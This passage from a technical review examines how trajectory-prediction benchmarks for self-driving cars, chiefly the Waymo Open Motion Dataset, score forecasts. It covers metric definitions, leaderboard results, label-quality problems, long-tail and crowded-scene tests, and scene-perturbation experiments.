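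Neither formula includes the probabilities, so the scores are 0.85 and 1.6 metres whether the predictor gave "go straight" a probability of 0.10 or 0.001. That difference can determine whether the self-driving car slows down. Adding forecasts can also lower a minimum but never raise it, and Ettinger and colleagues found that minADE kept improving as they allowed more forecasts per road user.

The miss rate is the share of road users for which no forecast comes close enough at time *T*:

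$$\text{MR}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb 1\Bigl[\text{no } k \text{ has } |d^{\,\text{lat}}_{i,k}|<s(v_i)\,\lambda^{\text{lat}}_T \text{ and } |d^{\,\text{lon}}_{i,k}|<s(v_i)\,\lambda^{\text{lon}}_T\Bigr]$$

Here *d* is the error to the side (lat) or along the direction of travel (lon). The limits λ are 1 metre to the side and 2 metres along the direction of travel at three seconds, 1.8 and 3.6 at five seconds, and 3 and 6 at eight. The factor *s* is 0.5 when the road user's speed *v* at the moment of the forecast is below 1.4 metres per second, and rises steadily to 1 at 11 metres per second. The oncoming car is going faster than that, so the full limits apply, and an error of 1.6 metres at eight seconds is well inside them.

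These limits do not depend on how dangerous an error is. The pedestrian at the kerb in the first section comes half a metre further into the road than forecast, but the forecast counts as a hit because the three-second limit along the direction of travel is 1 metre for someone at walking pace. The car pulling away in the next lane endangered no one, but the predictor placed it three metres short after four seconds. If that error grew steadily, it was 2.25 metres at three seconds, which counts as a miss. At eight seconds, the forecast for a fast car can be 2.9 metres off to one side, nearly a full lane, and still count as a hit.

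### Overlaps and ranking

The overlap rate checks whether a forecast would put a road user where somebody else was:

$$\text{OR}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb 1\Bigl[B(\hat y_{i,\text{top}}^{(t)})\cap B_j^{(t)}\neq\varnothing \text{ for some } j\neq i,\ t\le T\Bigr]$$

*B* is the rectangle that a road user occupies, and "top" means the forecast with the highest confidence. The oncoming car's top forecast is the right turn into an empty side road. This forecast overlaps nobody, so it gets a perfect overlap score even though the car did something else. The score also leaves out anyone who was not yet visible at the time of the forecast, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van two seconds later.

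Mean average precision (mAP) does use the confidences. Waymo first sorts road users into eight groups, or buckets, by the shape of the path they really took, such as straight, left turn or right U-turn. Within each bucket, it lists all the forecasts from the most to the least confident. For each road user, the most confident forecast that meets the miss-rate limits is a true positive, and every other forecast is a false positive. Going down the list to position *n*, precision *p* is the share of forecasts so far that are true positives, and recall *r* is the share of road users matched so far. Then

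$$\text{AP}=\sum_n (r_n-r_{n-1})\max_{m\ge n}p_m,\qquad \text{mAP}=\frac18\sum_{b=1}^{8}\text{AP}_b$$

Suppose the predictor gives the oncoming car six modes. One right turn has a probability of 0.70, four variants of it have 0.05 each, and "go straight" has 0.10. The car goes straight, so the correct mode ranks second by probability, precision at that rank is 1/2, and AP for this car alone is 0.50. If "go straight" instead has a probability of 0.001, it drops to sixth place and AP falls to 1/6, or 0.17, while minADE stays at 0.85 metres.

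Ettinger and colleagues introduced mAP partly for this reason. The score depends only on the order of the confidences, as Waymo openly states, so they go too far in describing it as a measure of how well calibrated the confidences are. If a developer cubed every confidence that a predictor produced, 0.10 would become 0.001 and 0.90 would become 0.73. The order of all the forecasts in the dataset would stay the same, and so would the mAP. But a planner that ignores forecasts below 1% would now ignore the one that started at 0.10.

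The leaderboard now ranks entries by soft mAP, which differs from ordinary mAP only in that it ignores a second matching forecast for the same road user instead of counting it as a false positive. Suppose a bucket holds two cars. Two forecasts match the first, with confidences of 0.6 and 0.5, and one matches the second, with 0.4. Under ordinary mAP, the duplicate lowers precision at the third-ranked forecast to 2/3, giving an AP of 0.83. Soft mAP gives 1.0, so near-duplicates don't directly lower an entrant's score.

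The Argoverse benchmarks use Brier-minFDE, a score that depends on the size of the probability. *Recover to Predict* (2026) gives its formula, which adds (1 − *p*)² to the final error of the best path, where *p* is that path's probability. The forecast for the oncoming car scores 1.6 + 0.81 = 2.41 with a probability of 0.10 and 2.60 with 0.001. Making the true future a hundred times less likely therefore raises the score by only as much as 19 centimetres of extra final error. The likelihood of the recorded path, which some researchers report, is more sensitive. Its negative logarithm rises from 2.3 to 6.9 if only the probability changes.

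### The 2021 baseline

Ettinger and colleagues published the dataset with results for an LSTM, an older kind of sequence network, that also received information about the map, signals and neighbours. On the standard validation set, its minADE for vehicles at eight seconds was 1.34 metres and its miss rate was 0.25. A method that assumes every vehicle keeps its speed and direction scored 11.0 metres and 0.95, though it produced one forecast instead of six. On the interactive split with joint scoring, the LSTM's minADE was 2.42 metres and its miss rate was 0.66.

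These two pairs of numbers are not directly comparable. Joint scoring moves the average over the *M* road users inside the minimum:

$$\text{minADE}_{\text{joint}}=\min_k\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert\hat y_{j,k}^{(t)}-y_j^{*(t)}\rVert$$

Under joint scoring, the paths for both cars must come from the same forecast. The prediction counts as a miss unless at least one joint forecast has both cars within the limits. If a predictor gets each of two cars within the limits 75% of the time, independently, it gets both within the limits only 56% of the time. The miss rate therefore rises from 25% to 44% with no change in the forecasts.

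The baseline also forecast each car separately rather than predicting the two jointly. The team then multiplied the two paths' probabilities for each of the 36 possible pairings and kept the six most probable, so the correct pairing could be discarded. The pairs in the interactive split are harder to forecast as well. Ettinger and colleagues name all these causes but do not measure how much each contributes.

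In a simpler LSTM without the added information, joint training cut the eight-second minADE on the interactive split from 4.16 to 3.81 metres but made no difference at three seconds. The full network did poorly on pedestrians, with a joint miss rate of 1.00 on the interactive validation set and 0.89 on the test set.

### Leaderboard results

Waymo hides the futures in the test set and limits each entrant to three submissions every 30 days, which makes it harder to tune a predictor to the test set. *MTR v3* (Shi, Shi and Jiang, 2024) won the 2024 single-agent challenge with a soft mAP of 0.4967. It used lidar data and combined the forecasts of several networks (an ensemble). Its minADE was 0.56 metres and its miss rate was 11%. Those figures average over three time horizons and all types of road user, including slow pedestrians, so they are not comparable with the 1.34 metres from 2021.

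*Parallel ModeSeq* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) won the 2025 challenge, which was about interaction. The table shows its result with some others on the same task, averaged over horizons and types.

| Predictor | Soft mAP | Miss rate | minADE | minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's LSTM baseline | 0.07 | 77.5% | 1.91 m | 5.03 m |
| MotionDiffuser | 0.20 | 43.0% | 0.86 m | 1.95 m |
| RetroMotion | 0.26 | 43.5% | 0.93 m | 2.09 m |
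| *IMPACT* | 0.27 | 43.2% | 0.97 m | 2.27 m |
| Parallel ModeSeq | 0.30 | 37.8% | 0.77 m | 1.69 m |

Waymo's interaction prediction task covers exactly two road users per scene, according to its *Interaction Prediction* page and the winners' report. A table caption in Zhou and colleagues' 2026 paper wrongly gives a range of two to eight. The leaderboard therefore contains no evidence about forecasting eight road users jointly, which matters for crowded junctions.

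Since the baseline, the miss rate has halved and the final error has fallen by two-thirds. But for 38% of pairs, none of the best predictor's six joint forecasts puts both road users within the limits. The order of the middle rows depends on which score is used. *IMPACT* beats MotionDiffuser by a third on soft mAP, but its distance errors are larger and its miss rate is about the same, so the improvement is mainly in how it ranks its forecasts.

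Some of the winners' gain may come from training for the score itself. Zhou and colleagues used Waymo's own miss-rate limits during training to decide which joint forecast counts as a match. They added a term that pushes the confidence of a matching forecast above that of the others, which is the ordering that mAP rewards. This is legitimate in a competition, but the benchmark's definition of a match then also shapes what the predictor learns.

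The overlap rate has hardly changed. On the single-agent test set, *IMPACT* reports a rate of 12.7% for the original Motion Transformer and 12.6% for its own best version, while soft mAP rose from 0.44 to 0.48. About one in eight top-ranked forecasts still places a road user where another was recorded.

Waymo held no formal challenge in 2026, but its *Challenges* page says the leaderboards remain open to new entries. A snapshot published that year by Parallel ModeSeq's developers still showed the model in first place on the interaction leaderboard.

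### Comparing the recordings with Phoenix traffic

All of these scores treat the recorded path as the truth. In *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) checked the recordings against data collected independently of Waymo. In January 2023, they used a helicopter with an 8K camera to follow driverless robotaxis around Phoenix and nearby Chandler, and extracted the paths of the robotaxis and the traffic around them. They estimated their measurement error by comparing 60 travelled distances with positions marked by hand, and found a standard deviation of about 1.1 metres along the road.

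They then compared three kinds of driving: setting off when a signal turns green, braking to a stop behind another vehicle, and changing lanes.

| Situation | Phoenix cases | WOMD cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sets off behind a human | 110 | 1,788 | No clear difference (p = 0.13) |
| Human sets off behind a robotaxi | 10 | 73 | No clear difference (p = 0.17) |
| Robotaxi sets off behind a human | 7 | 169 | Phoenix gaps about 2 s, shorter than any in WOMD |
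| Braking to a stop | 38 | 775 | Different (p < 0.0001) |
| Robotaxi changes lanes | 13 | 200 | Different (p = 0.009) |

For braking and lane changes, Zhang and colleagues measured how much two manoeuvres differed in spacing and speed, after stretching or compressing time so that a slower reaction would not count as a difference. They corrected for their camera error by adding more noise of the same kind, measuring how much the differences grew, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The Phoenix manoeuvres differed more from those in WOMD than the WOMD manoeuvres did from one another. They conclude that WOMD contains too few short gaps and too little hard braking.

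The direction of this result is believable, but the p-values overstate the evidence for it. The braking test shuffled 29,450 distances between Phoenix and WOMD manoeuvres as if they were independent, although they all came from only 38 Phoenix manoeuvres. The lane-change result is based on 13 Phoenix manoeuvres. The clearest differences are also in how robotaxis drive, and their software had changed a good deal between the WOMD recordings, made before 2021, and the flights in 2023. A predictor mostly has to forecast what people do, and the two direct comparisons of human drivers found no clear difference.

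Zhang and colleagues compared human drivers in WOMD with those in a 2005 study of traffic-camera video from three US intersections. In WOMD, the second car in a queue crossed the line 2.89 seconds after the first on average, compared with 2.31 seconds in the older study, and the gaps were also longer at every later position. But the recordings were made many years apart at different intersections, and the team says it cannot separate the effects of newer software, different roads and Waymo's processing of the data.

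### What smoothing and clean labels hide

Waymo's processing is a plausible cause because the offline system smooths each path using earlier and later frames. Zhang and colleagues argue that this can smooth out the events that matter most for safety, such as sudden braking for a hazard. A predictor trained on the smoothed data would predict gentler stops than drivers make, and the benchmark would not detect this error because its test labels come from the same system.

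Smoothing could also leak information about the future into the predictor's input. Suppose a car brakes hard just after the forecast is made. If the offline system has blended later frames into earlier ones, the car may already appear to slow down in the one second of history that the predictor receives. A predictor in a real car would not see this early slowing. Ettinger and colleagues' comparison with human labellers would not have caught the problem, since it measured errors in position, not in the timing of speed changes.

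Jitter in the labels may also harm a predictor. *Training Trajectory Predictors Without Ground-Truth Data* (2025) found unnatural oscillations in the reference paths of nuScenes and KITTI, an older driving dataset, and reports that predictors trained on smoother estimated paths made smaller errors than those trained on the reference paths. The evidence is weak because the test covered only six short sequences and forecasts of 1.5 seconds.

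Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that 71.7% of the traffic signal states in WOMD's raw data are unknown or missing. This may be why adding signals to the 2021 baseline, when it already had the map and the neighbours, cut its vehicle minADE only from 1.36 to 1.34 metres.

The benchmark differs most from a car on the road in tracking. WOMD supplies each road user's history under one fixed identity. *HiMAP* (2026) notes that on-board trackers often break a path into pieces or swap identities in crowded or partly hidden scenes, and that most published trackers score below 72% on a standard measure of identity consistency. If two pedestrians pass each other at the kerb and the tracker swaps them, the predictor receives a history in which a person seems to turn round. Nearly all forecasting methods nevertheless assume reliable tracks, so a leaderboard cannot show which of them would cope with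 such errors.

Running the benchmark on real perception output would help, but the scoring software would first have to match each detected object to one in the recording. Wang and colleagues point out that a missed or misplaced detection changes which true path a forecast is scored against, so the result mixes the quality of the detector with that of the predictor.

The main argument in the benchmark's defence is that Ettinger and colleagues chose offline labels so that researchers could study how road users behave without also having to overcome sensor noise. Noisy labels limit how low any predictor's minADE can go, and near that limit a better model of human behaviour may score no better than a worse one. Clean labels are therefore the right choice for comparing predictors. But some predictors may lose more accuracy than others when their input comes from a car's own sensors, which could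 change the leaderboard ranking.

Waymo does not present the dataset as a safety test. Its *About* page allows the dataset to be used only for research "and not for evaluation of any real-life performance of any vehicle".

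## Accuracy in rare, crowded and dangerous scenes

An average over a whole dataset can hide failures in its few dangerous scenes, so researchers have tested these scenes separately. Some sorted existing recordings by difficulty or danger and scored the hard ones on their own, and others collected new recordings of unusual situations. The results depend heavily on how the researchers decide which scenes are hard.

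### Four kinds of rarity

The oncoming car at the junction could belong to the long tail for any of four reasons. It might move unusually, for example by making a U-turn. The predictor might forecast its path badly. The car might come close to hitting somebody. Or the scene might combine events that are common in the training data but never appear together there, such as a U-turn beside an overtaking cyclist.

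Rao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL*, checked how much the first three overlap. They ranked road users in the nuScenes validation data by a baseline predictor's error, by collision risk and by complexity of movement. Collision risk was the inverse of time to collision, the time until two road users would collide if neither changed course or speed. Complexity combined sudden changes in acceleration with the rate of turning. They compared the top 5% of each ranking using Jaccard similarity, the number of cases on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The last column shows this as the share of one list that also appears on the other.

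| Top 5% by | Jaccard similarity | Shared cases |
|---|---|---|
| Error and collision risk | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Error and complexity | 4.8% | 9.2% |
| Collision risk and complexity | 5.7% | 10.8% |
| Any two unrelated rankings | 2.6% | 5.0% |

The cases with the largest errors were, if anything, less likely than average to be among the riskiest. With a looser cut-off of 20%, the similarity between the highest-error cases and the riskiest ones was 10.7%, close to the 11.1% expected by chance. Testing a predictor on the cases where its errors are largest is therefore a poor way to test it on dangerous ones.

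Risky cases were still somewhat harder to predict on average. At the end of a six-second forecast, Rao and colleagues' own predictor had an error of 1.50 metres for the riskiest 1% of cases and 0.79 metres for the ordinary 95%. But some dangerous behaviour is easy to forecast, such as steadily following too closely, which Rao and colleagues suggest is included in the riskiest 1%.

### When a predictor's errors define the tail

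Many studies define the tail as the 1% of cases in which a particular predictor made its largest errors. That predictor does badly on the tail by definition, so its poor performance there is not evidence that rarity or danger caused the errors.

The definition also makes the next predictor look better on the tail than it is. Suppose two predictors are equally good, and half of the variation in their errors comes from the scene and half from chance differences in training. On the 1% of cases where the first did worst, the second's errors will exceed the average by only about half as much as the first's, so the second will seem much better on the tail.

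Rao and colleagues ran tests of both kinds. On the 1% of cases with the largest baseline errors, their predictor's final error was 28.8% lower than the next best predictor's. When each predictor was scored on its own worst 1% of cases, the difference was only 8.4% (17.2 metres against 18.8). The first test used two-second forecasts and the second used six-second forecasts, and the competing predictors were different, so the choice of cases may not explain the whole gap between the two results.

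Scoring each predictor on its own worst cases is fairer, although the scenes then differ somewhat between predictors. It can also change which predictor ranks best. A version of the Motion Transformer had the lowest average error of the five predictors in the second test, but its final error on its worst 1% of cases was 21.7 metres, the second highest.

### Holding risky scenes out of training

*SafeShift* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2023) selected dangerous scenes from about 170,000 in WOMD, without using any predictor's errors. Many of these scenes look harmless only because somebody braked or swerved in time. To find them, the team worked out what would have happened if one road user had continued along its lane at the same speed, as a distracted driver might. They scored the recorded and counterfactual paths against everyone else's recorded movement, using measures such as time to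 collision and the braking needed to avoid a crash, and kept the higher score.

The team then trained the Motion Transformer on the 80% of scenes with the lowest scores and tested it on the other 20%. For comparison, they also divided the scenes at random and by the shape of the roads and paths. The collision rate in the table is the average number of other road users that a forecast path hits if they follow their recorded paths.

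| Division of scenes | Average error: validation | Average error: held out | Collision rate: validation | Collision rate: held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.062 | 0.061 |
| By road and path shape | 0.69 m | 0.71 m | 0.060 | 0.051 |
| By risk | 0.72 m | 0.74 m | 0.044 | 0.100 |

In the risky scenes, the collision rate more than doubled while the average error grew by only two centimetres, so a benchmark that measured only distance would not have shown the increase in collisions.

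A lack of training on risky scenes may not explain why the predictor did worse in them. Road users in these scenes are closer together, so a forecast that is wrong by the same distance is more likely to cross someone else's path. Even the recorded paths "collided" more than three times as often in risky scenes (a rate of 0.017 against 0.005), probably because small measurement errors are more likely to make paths overlap when gaps are tight.

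Weighting the two collision rates in the table's last row by their share of scenes, 80% at 0.044 and 20% at 0.100, gives 0.055 for the full mix. The same network trained on a random mix scored 0.061. This comparison is approximate because the published rates are averages over vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, but it suggests that leaving the risky scenes out of training did little harm. *SafeShift* therefore supports the claim that ordinary errors are more dangerous in tight scenes better than it supports the claim that predictors fail when danger is unfamiliar.

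### Unfamiliar combinations

Stoler, Francis and Oh (2025), in *LongComp*, tested the fourth kind of rarity. They divided each road user's situation into an "ego" context and a "social" context. The ego context covered the road user's own movement and surroundings, such as speed and distance to a stop sign. The social context covered nearby road users and how fast they were approaching. The researchers used k-means clustering to sort each context into 11 types, giving 121 possible combinations. They used only movement before the forecast to define the types, so what happened afterwards could not affect how a case was grouped.

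The team trained the Motion Transformer on some combinations and tested it on others. In the closed-world setting, the training data contained both halves of every test combination, but never together. In the open-world setting, at least one half of each test combination was absent from the training data.

| Setting | Average error: familiar | Average error: unfamiliar | Final error: familiar | Final error: unfamiliar |
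|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed world | 2.11 m | 2.11 m | 4.63 m | 4.99 m |
| Open world | 1.97 m | 2.12 m | 4.33 m | 5.15 m |

These errors are larger than most because the team gave easy, medium and hard cases equal weight. Averaged over these two measures and Brier-minFDE, errors rose by 5.0% in the closed world and 14.7% in the open world.

Part of the rise could reflect difficulty instead of novelty, because the team deliberately held out types that were hard for a Kalman filter, which here extrapolates recent motion. But by that measure, the test cases were about 20% harder than the validation cases in both settings, so difficulty alone does not explain why the open-world rise was three times as large. This argument is persuasive, although a Kalman filter gives only a crude measure of what is hard for a neural network.

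To reduce the drop, the team added a set of small modules that the network mixes according to the context, and trained it to estimate how hard each case is. The team reports that the rises in error fell to 2.8% in the closed world and 11.5% in the open world. But these figures compare the new network on unfamiliar cases with the old network on familiar ones, and the additions improved accuracy on familiar cases too. When the new network is used for both, the rise is 7.2% in the closed world, which is larger than the old network's, and 12.8% in the open world. In the closed world, the additions therefore helped more with familiar combinations than with unfamiliar ones.

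### Crowded scenes

The number of pairs of road users that might affect one another grows quickly in a crowd, from 45 among ten road users to 1,225 among 50. On-board trackers also mistake one road user for another more often in crowds. But crowded traffic is usually slower, which makes distance errors smaller. Suppose a predictor misjudges a car's speed by 20%. After three seconds, the error is 8.4 metres for a car travelling at 14 metres per second on an open road, and 1.2 metres for one travelling at 2 metres per second through a busy junction. The second forecast scores much better, although 1.2 metres may be the whole gap between two cars.

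This may explain a surprising result from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond ADE and FDE*. They scored three-second forecasts from AgentFormer, a 2021 predictor, on nuScenes separately for different numbers of road users, with and without a map.

| Road users in scene | Average error, with map | Final error, with map | Final error, without map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 m | 4.67 m | 5.16 m |
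| 2–3 | 2.02 m | 4.30 m | 4.72 m |
| 4–8 | 1.86 m | 3.88 m | 4.15 m |
| 9 or more | 1.82 m | 3.71 m | 4.17 m |

Errors fell as scenes became busier, but Liu and colleagues did not separate density from speed, so the table does not show that interaction makes people easier to predict. Even the busiest group averages only 11 road users, far fewer than many WOMD scenes contain. The errors are also strangely large for three-second forecasts that allow 20 attempts, so the trend in the errors is more informative than their size.

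The map reduced the final error by 11% in the busiest scenes and 7% in those with four to eight road users. The team attributes the difference to additional neighbours, which can give the predictor misleading signals that the road layout helps to filter out. Road shape mattered more than density. With the map, the final error was 4.97 metres on curves and 3.81 metres on straight roads.

*A Trajectory Generator for High-Density Traffic and Diverse Agent-Interaction Scenarios* (2025) tested two recent predictors, QCNet and DeMo, in dense traffic after training them on Argoverse 2. Both became less accurate as the number of interacting road users grew. Adding synthetic scenes with more than 50 road users to the training data improved accuracy. In scenes with more than 90 road users, it cut the miss rate by 4.7% for QCNet and 13.1% for DeMo.

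The relationship may reverse again in the heaviest traffic. *V2X-RECT* (2025) compares two predictors that use data shared between vehicles and roadside sensors. The older one became much less accurate as the number of road users rose towards 490, while the accuracy of the newer one, which filters out redundant interactions, stayed fairly steady. The trend did not continue above 490. *V2X-RECT* suggests that drivers in such dense traffic go slower and attempt fewer lane changes and overtakes, which makes their paths easier to forecast.

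Filtering seems to help because most neighbours are irrelevant. *Super Agents and Confounders* (2026) uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, to estimate how much each neighbour improves or worsens a forecast. Only a small subset of neighbours improved accuracy, and many reduced it. A predictor can fail in a crowd because someone irrelevant to the road user it is forecasting influences the forecast. None of these density studies measured whether such mistakes would have changed the self-driving car's plan.

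### Moving to another dataset

Even an ordinary scene may differ from a predictor's training data if it was recorded somewhere else. *UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024) put several datasets into one framework and found that predictors trained on one dataset were significantly less accurate on another. Training on larger and more varied data improved accuracy substantially and set a new record on nuScenes.

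A new dataset changes several things at once, including the roads, drivers, sensors, labelling and rules for selecting scenes, so the loss of accuracy is not a direct estimate of what happens when a company takes the same cars to a new city. *LongComp*'s open-world test changes fewer of these because all of its cases come from WOMD. Errors still rose by 14.7%, so predictors can lose accuracy even when the sensors and labels stay the same.

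### The seconds before a crash

"Risky" in all these tests means that a formula gave the scene a high score. Prediction datasets contain almost no real crashes. One exception is SHRP2, an American study that recorded everyday driving with sensors and cameras inside people's cars. Its recordings are labeled as crashes, near-crashes or safe driving, and other researchers have reconstructed overhead views of the traffic around each car.

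Ning, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *From Cues to Horizons*, trained a predictor on this reconstruction. The predictor received three seconds of movement and produced six possible paths for the next five seconds. The errors in the table are for the path closest to the actual one.

| Situation | Share of data | Average error | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision within 5 seconds | 5.2% | 1.13 m | 2.51 m |
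| Collision within 10 seconds | 9.8% | 1.05 m | 2.40 m |
| No collision | 90.2% | 0.96 m | 2.36 m |

Just before a collision, the average error was 18% higher than in ordinary driving and the final error was 6% higher. These increases are fairly small, but the table omits the probability the predictor assigned to the closest path. The most probable path was much less accurate. Across the whole dataset, its root-mean-square error at four seconds was 4.98 metres, while the closest path was off by 1.46 metres on average. Root-mean-square error gives large misses extra weight, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. A planner that followed the most probable path may therefore have had much less warning than the table suggests.

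The task was also easier in one respect than a self-driving car's, because the predictor forecast the motion of the car that carried the sensors, whereas a self-driving car must forecast vehicles it sees only from outside. The reconstruction lacked lane information, and the predictor considered only other vehicles, so the result does not cover pedestrians or cyclists. Ning and colleagues note that SHRP2 is small. They give results by risk level only for versions of their own predictor, so it is unknown whether other predictors lose more accuracy before a crash.

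### Training for the tail

The simplest way to improve a predictor on rare cases is to train it on those cases more often. In *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model*, Park, Surana and colleagues (2025) tried this on WOMD with QCNet. The average error on the hardest 1% fell from 4.81 to 4.30 metres, but the final error over all cases rose from 0.654 to 0.668 metres. They attribute this rise to overfitting, because the network trains repeatedly on the same few scenes.

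The GALTraj method trains the predictor normally for two-thirds of the planned time, then finds the scenes where errors are still large. A diffusion model generates new versions of each of these scenes. The road user that the predictor got wrong stays close to its recorded path, those interacting with it may move more freely, and the rest may move in almost any way that keeps them on the road and out of collisions. The predictor then trains on the new scenes, and the process repeats.

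GALTraj reduced QCNet's error on the hardest 1% of cases to 3.43 metres and its final error over all cases to 0.558 metres, so the rare cases did not improve at the expense of the common ones. The hardest 1% were the cases where the pretrained predictor had the largest errors, which exaggerates the gain for the reason given earlier. But the 99.9th percentile error, calculated separately for each version, also fell from 8.42 to 6.05 metres, so much of the improvement is probably real. The Motion Transformer improved too, though its overall gain was smaller.

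Rao and colleagues instead trained their network to recognise the three kinds of difficulty they had defined and to group similar hard cases together. On the ordinary 95% of nuScenes cases, its average error was 0.16 metres, compared with 0.14 for the best rival. That small loss of accuracy is worth accepting for better results on the hard cases.

*SafeShift* reports a much larger loss of accuracy. Its remedy gave risky cases more weight and rewarded the predictor for assigning high confidence to paths that avoid other road users' recorded movements. In the held-out scenes, the Motion Transformer's collision rate fell by 14%, but its average error grew from 0.74 to 0.89 metres and its mean average precision dropped from 0.30 to 0.22. Stoler and colleagues understate this loss by calling it a slight decrease in performance.

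Some drivers fail to give way, and a self-driving car's planner has to allow for that possibility. A predictor trained to avoid collisions in its forecasts may stop predicting this behaviour, so a lower collision rate in the forecasts is hard to interpret as a safety improvement.

### Counting large errors

In *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections*, Avineri, Gil and Aperstein (2026) aimed to reduce large errors. They used drone recordings of one junction in Aachen, Germany, to forecast pedestrians' movements 2.4 seconds ahead. During training, they weighted any error above one metre in either direction 20% more heavily than usual. The average error fell by only 9.5%, from 0.210 to 0.190 metres, but the number of forecasts with an average error above one metre fell by 35%, from 247 to 161. Adding information about approaching vehicles and crossing places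 reduced that number to 107.

The counts are less reliable than they appear because the 59,095 test forecasts come from only about a fifth of the 2,099 pedestrians recorded at the junction. Each of these pedestrians supplied at least 140 overlapping forecasts on average, so a few people who walked unpredictably could account for most of the 107 failures. The team also describes no separate validation set for choosing the training settings, so the choice may have favoured this test set.

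The researchers say that they chose the one-metre limit themselves and that their results are not evidence of fewer crashes. Like Waymo's miss-rate limits, it would miss the half-metre error about the pedestrian at the kerb. A limit low enough to catch that error would also catch a great many harmless ones.

### Human ratings of unusual situations

Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025) does not use distance to the recorded path as its main score. The dataset has 4,021 clips, totalling about 12 hours, of situations that occur less than 0.03% of the time. If that is a share of driving time, finding 12 hours of them would take at least 40,000 hours of driving. Each clip includes views from several cameras, the car's motion and a simple routing command, and the system under test must propose a path for the car.

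Suppose a mattress is lying in the lane and the recorded driver stopped behind it. A system that slows down and steers around it through an empty lane might finish ten metres from the recorded position. This would count as a serious error under a distance score, even though many people would consider it the better choice. Waymo therefore collected human judgements of possible paths, and its Rater Feedback Score measures how well a proposed path agrees with them. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, treats the score as a complement to average distance error.

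Ratings solve the problem of having only one recorded answer, but they depend on what people can judge from a clip. The score also applies to the car's own path, so a system could do well by being cautious without correctly forecasting anyone else's movement. According to a comparison in *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the dataset has no labels for the positions of other road users, so researchers cannot use it to check forecasts of how they move.

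Huang and colleagues' own dataset does include such labels, along with maps, for 20,000 clips from Motional's cars. To find unusual situations, they had a Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, watch front-camera video and rate the difficulty from 1 to 10. Human experts reviewed the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed 82% of them. They did not review the rest, so the 82% does not measure how many hard cases the model missed. A clip also qualified only if something unusual made the car change its behaviour, for example by braking or changing lanes. This rule excludes hazards that the car should have reacted to but did not.

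## Experiments that alter the scene

A perturbation test changes one thing in a recorded scene, keeps the rest, and runs the predictor again. This helps isolate the cause of an error, which is difficult with unaltered recordings because hard scenes differ from easy ones in many ways at once, such as density, speed and road shape. Suppose the oncoming car from the junction example is about to turn right. If deleting a van parked 60 metres down another street changes the forecast, the predictor was relying on the wrong cue. The right turn should disappear from the forecast when the side road is deleted from the map, and if the forecast stays the same, the predictor was not using the map.

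### Deleting irrelevant road users

In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had human labellers identify the road users that matter in the validation scenes of WOMD. Five people watched each 20-second clip and marked every road user whose presence would influence a human driver in the self-driving car's place. They were told to include any they were unsure about, and a single mark was enough to make a road user "causal". On average, only 13% of the road users in a scene were causal. They were typically 28 metres from the car, compared with 49 metres for road users in general.

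The team, from Google and Waymo, then deleted everyone else and had predictors forecast the path of the self-driving car itself, the only vehicle the labels covered. They tested MultiPath++, Wayformer and Scene Transformer, which places all road users in one shared map frame. Because errors can go up in one scene and down in another, the team measured the average size of the change:

$$\text{Abs}(\Delta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\text{minADE}_i^{\text{altered}}-\text{minADE}_i^{\text{original}}\bigr|$$

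| Predictor | minADE, original | minADE, after deletion | Average change per scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 m | 0.395 m | 0.141 m (37.5%) |
| Scene Transformer | 0.250 m | 0.265 m | 0.067 m (26.8%) |
| Wayformer | 0.393 m | 0.406 m | 0.101 m (25.7%) |

The headline change of 25–38%, from the last column, is easy to misread because it counts increases and decreases in error alike. Average accuracy worsened by only 3–6% for these three predictors. For example, if the error rises by 16 centimetres in one scene and falls by 12 in another, the average error rises by 2 centimetres, although the average change is 14. MultiPath++ became more accurate in 43% of scenes.

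The instability still matters, because the correct forecast had not changed. The change was less than 10 centimetres in most scenes, but more than a metre in a few, and as much as 8 metres in some. In one scene, the predictor no longer forecast the right turn that the car actually made. In another, some of the forecast paths turned right in the middle of a straight road. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that predictors partly infer the shape of the road from parked cars instead of reading it from the map.

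Much of the effect comes from deleting so many road users at once. When the team deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were causal ones, the error changed by an average of 0.051 metres across six versions of the predictors. Deleting the causal ones changed it by 0.145 metres, so the predictors did respond nearly three times as strongly to them.

Some of the remaining sensitivity may also be legitimate. In a queue of five cars, the labellers were expected to mark only the one directly ahead. But a good predictor could use the first car's braking to forecast that the whole queue will stop, so deleting that car removes useful information.

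More training data reduced the relative change, which fell from 37% with a tenth of the data to 25% with all of it for a version of MultiPath++ trained on all road users. Randomly deleting stationary road users during training, which requires no human labels, cut the average change from 0.226 to 0.183 metres and also improved ordinary accuracy. In a separate experiment, using human labels to choose whom to delete lowered the relative change only from 38% to 37%.

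### Crowds and retrained predictors

This instability matters most in crowds, where trackers make the most mistakes. Suppose 100 irrelevant people are in view, and each has a 1% chance of dropping out of the tracker's list in any tenth of a second. If the predictor runs ten times a second, one person disappears per run on average. If each disappearance shifts the forecast for the oncoming car, the self-driving car may brake and release for no visible reason.

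*Super Agents and Confounders* repeats the deletion test on the Motion Transformer and on EDA, a 2023 predictor that adapts its anchors to the scene. Deleting irrelevant road users changed the error by 12.7% and 17.0%, while deleting causal ones changed it by 61.7% and 72.7%. Both predictors distinguished causal from irrelevant road users much better than the predictors in the 2022 test, although differences in training make the comparison rough. Adding a module that compresses information about neighbours reduced the change in error from deleting irrelevant road users to 11.6% and 14.8%. It also reduced the change from deleting causal ones. The paper counts this as a further gain in robustness, which is doubtful because a forecast should change when a causal road user disappears.

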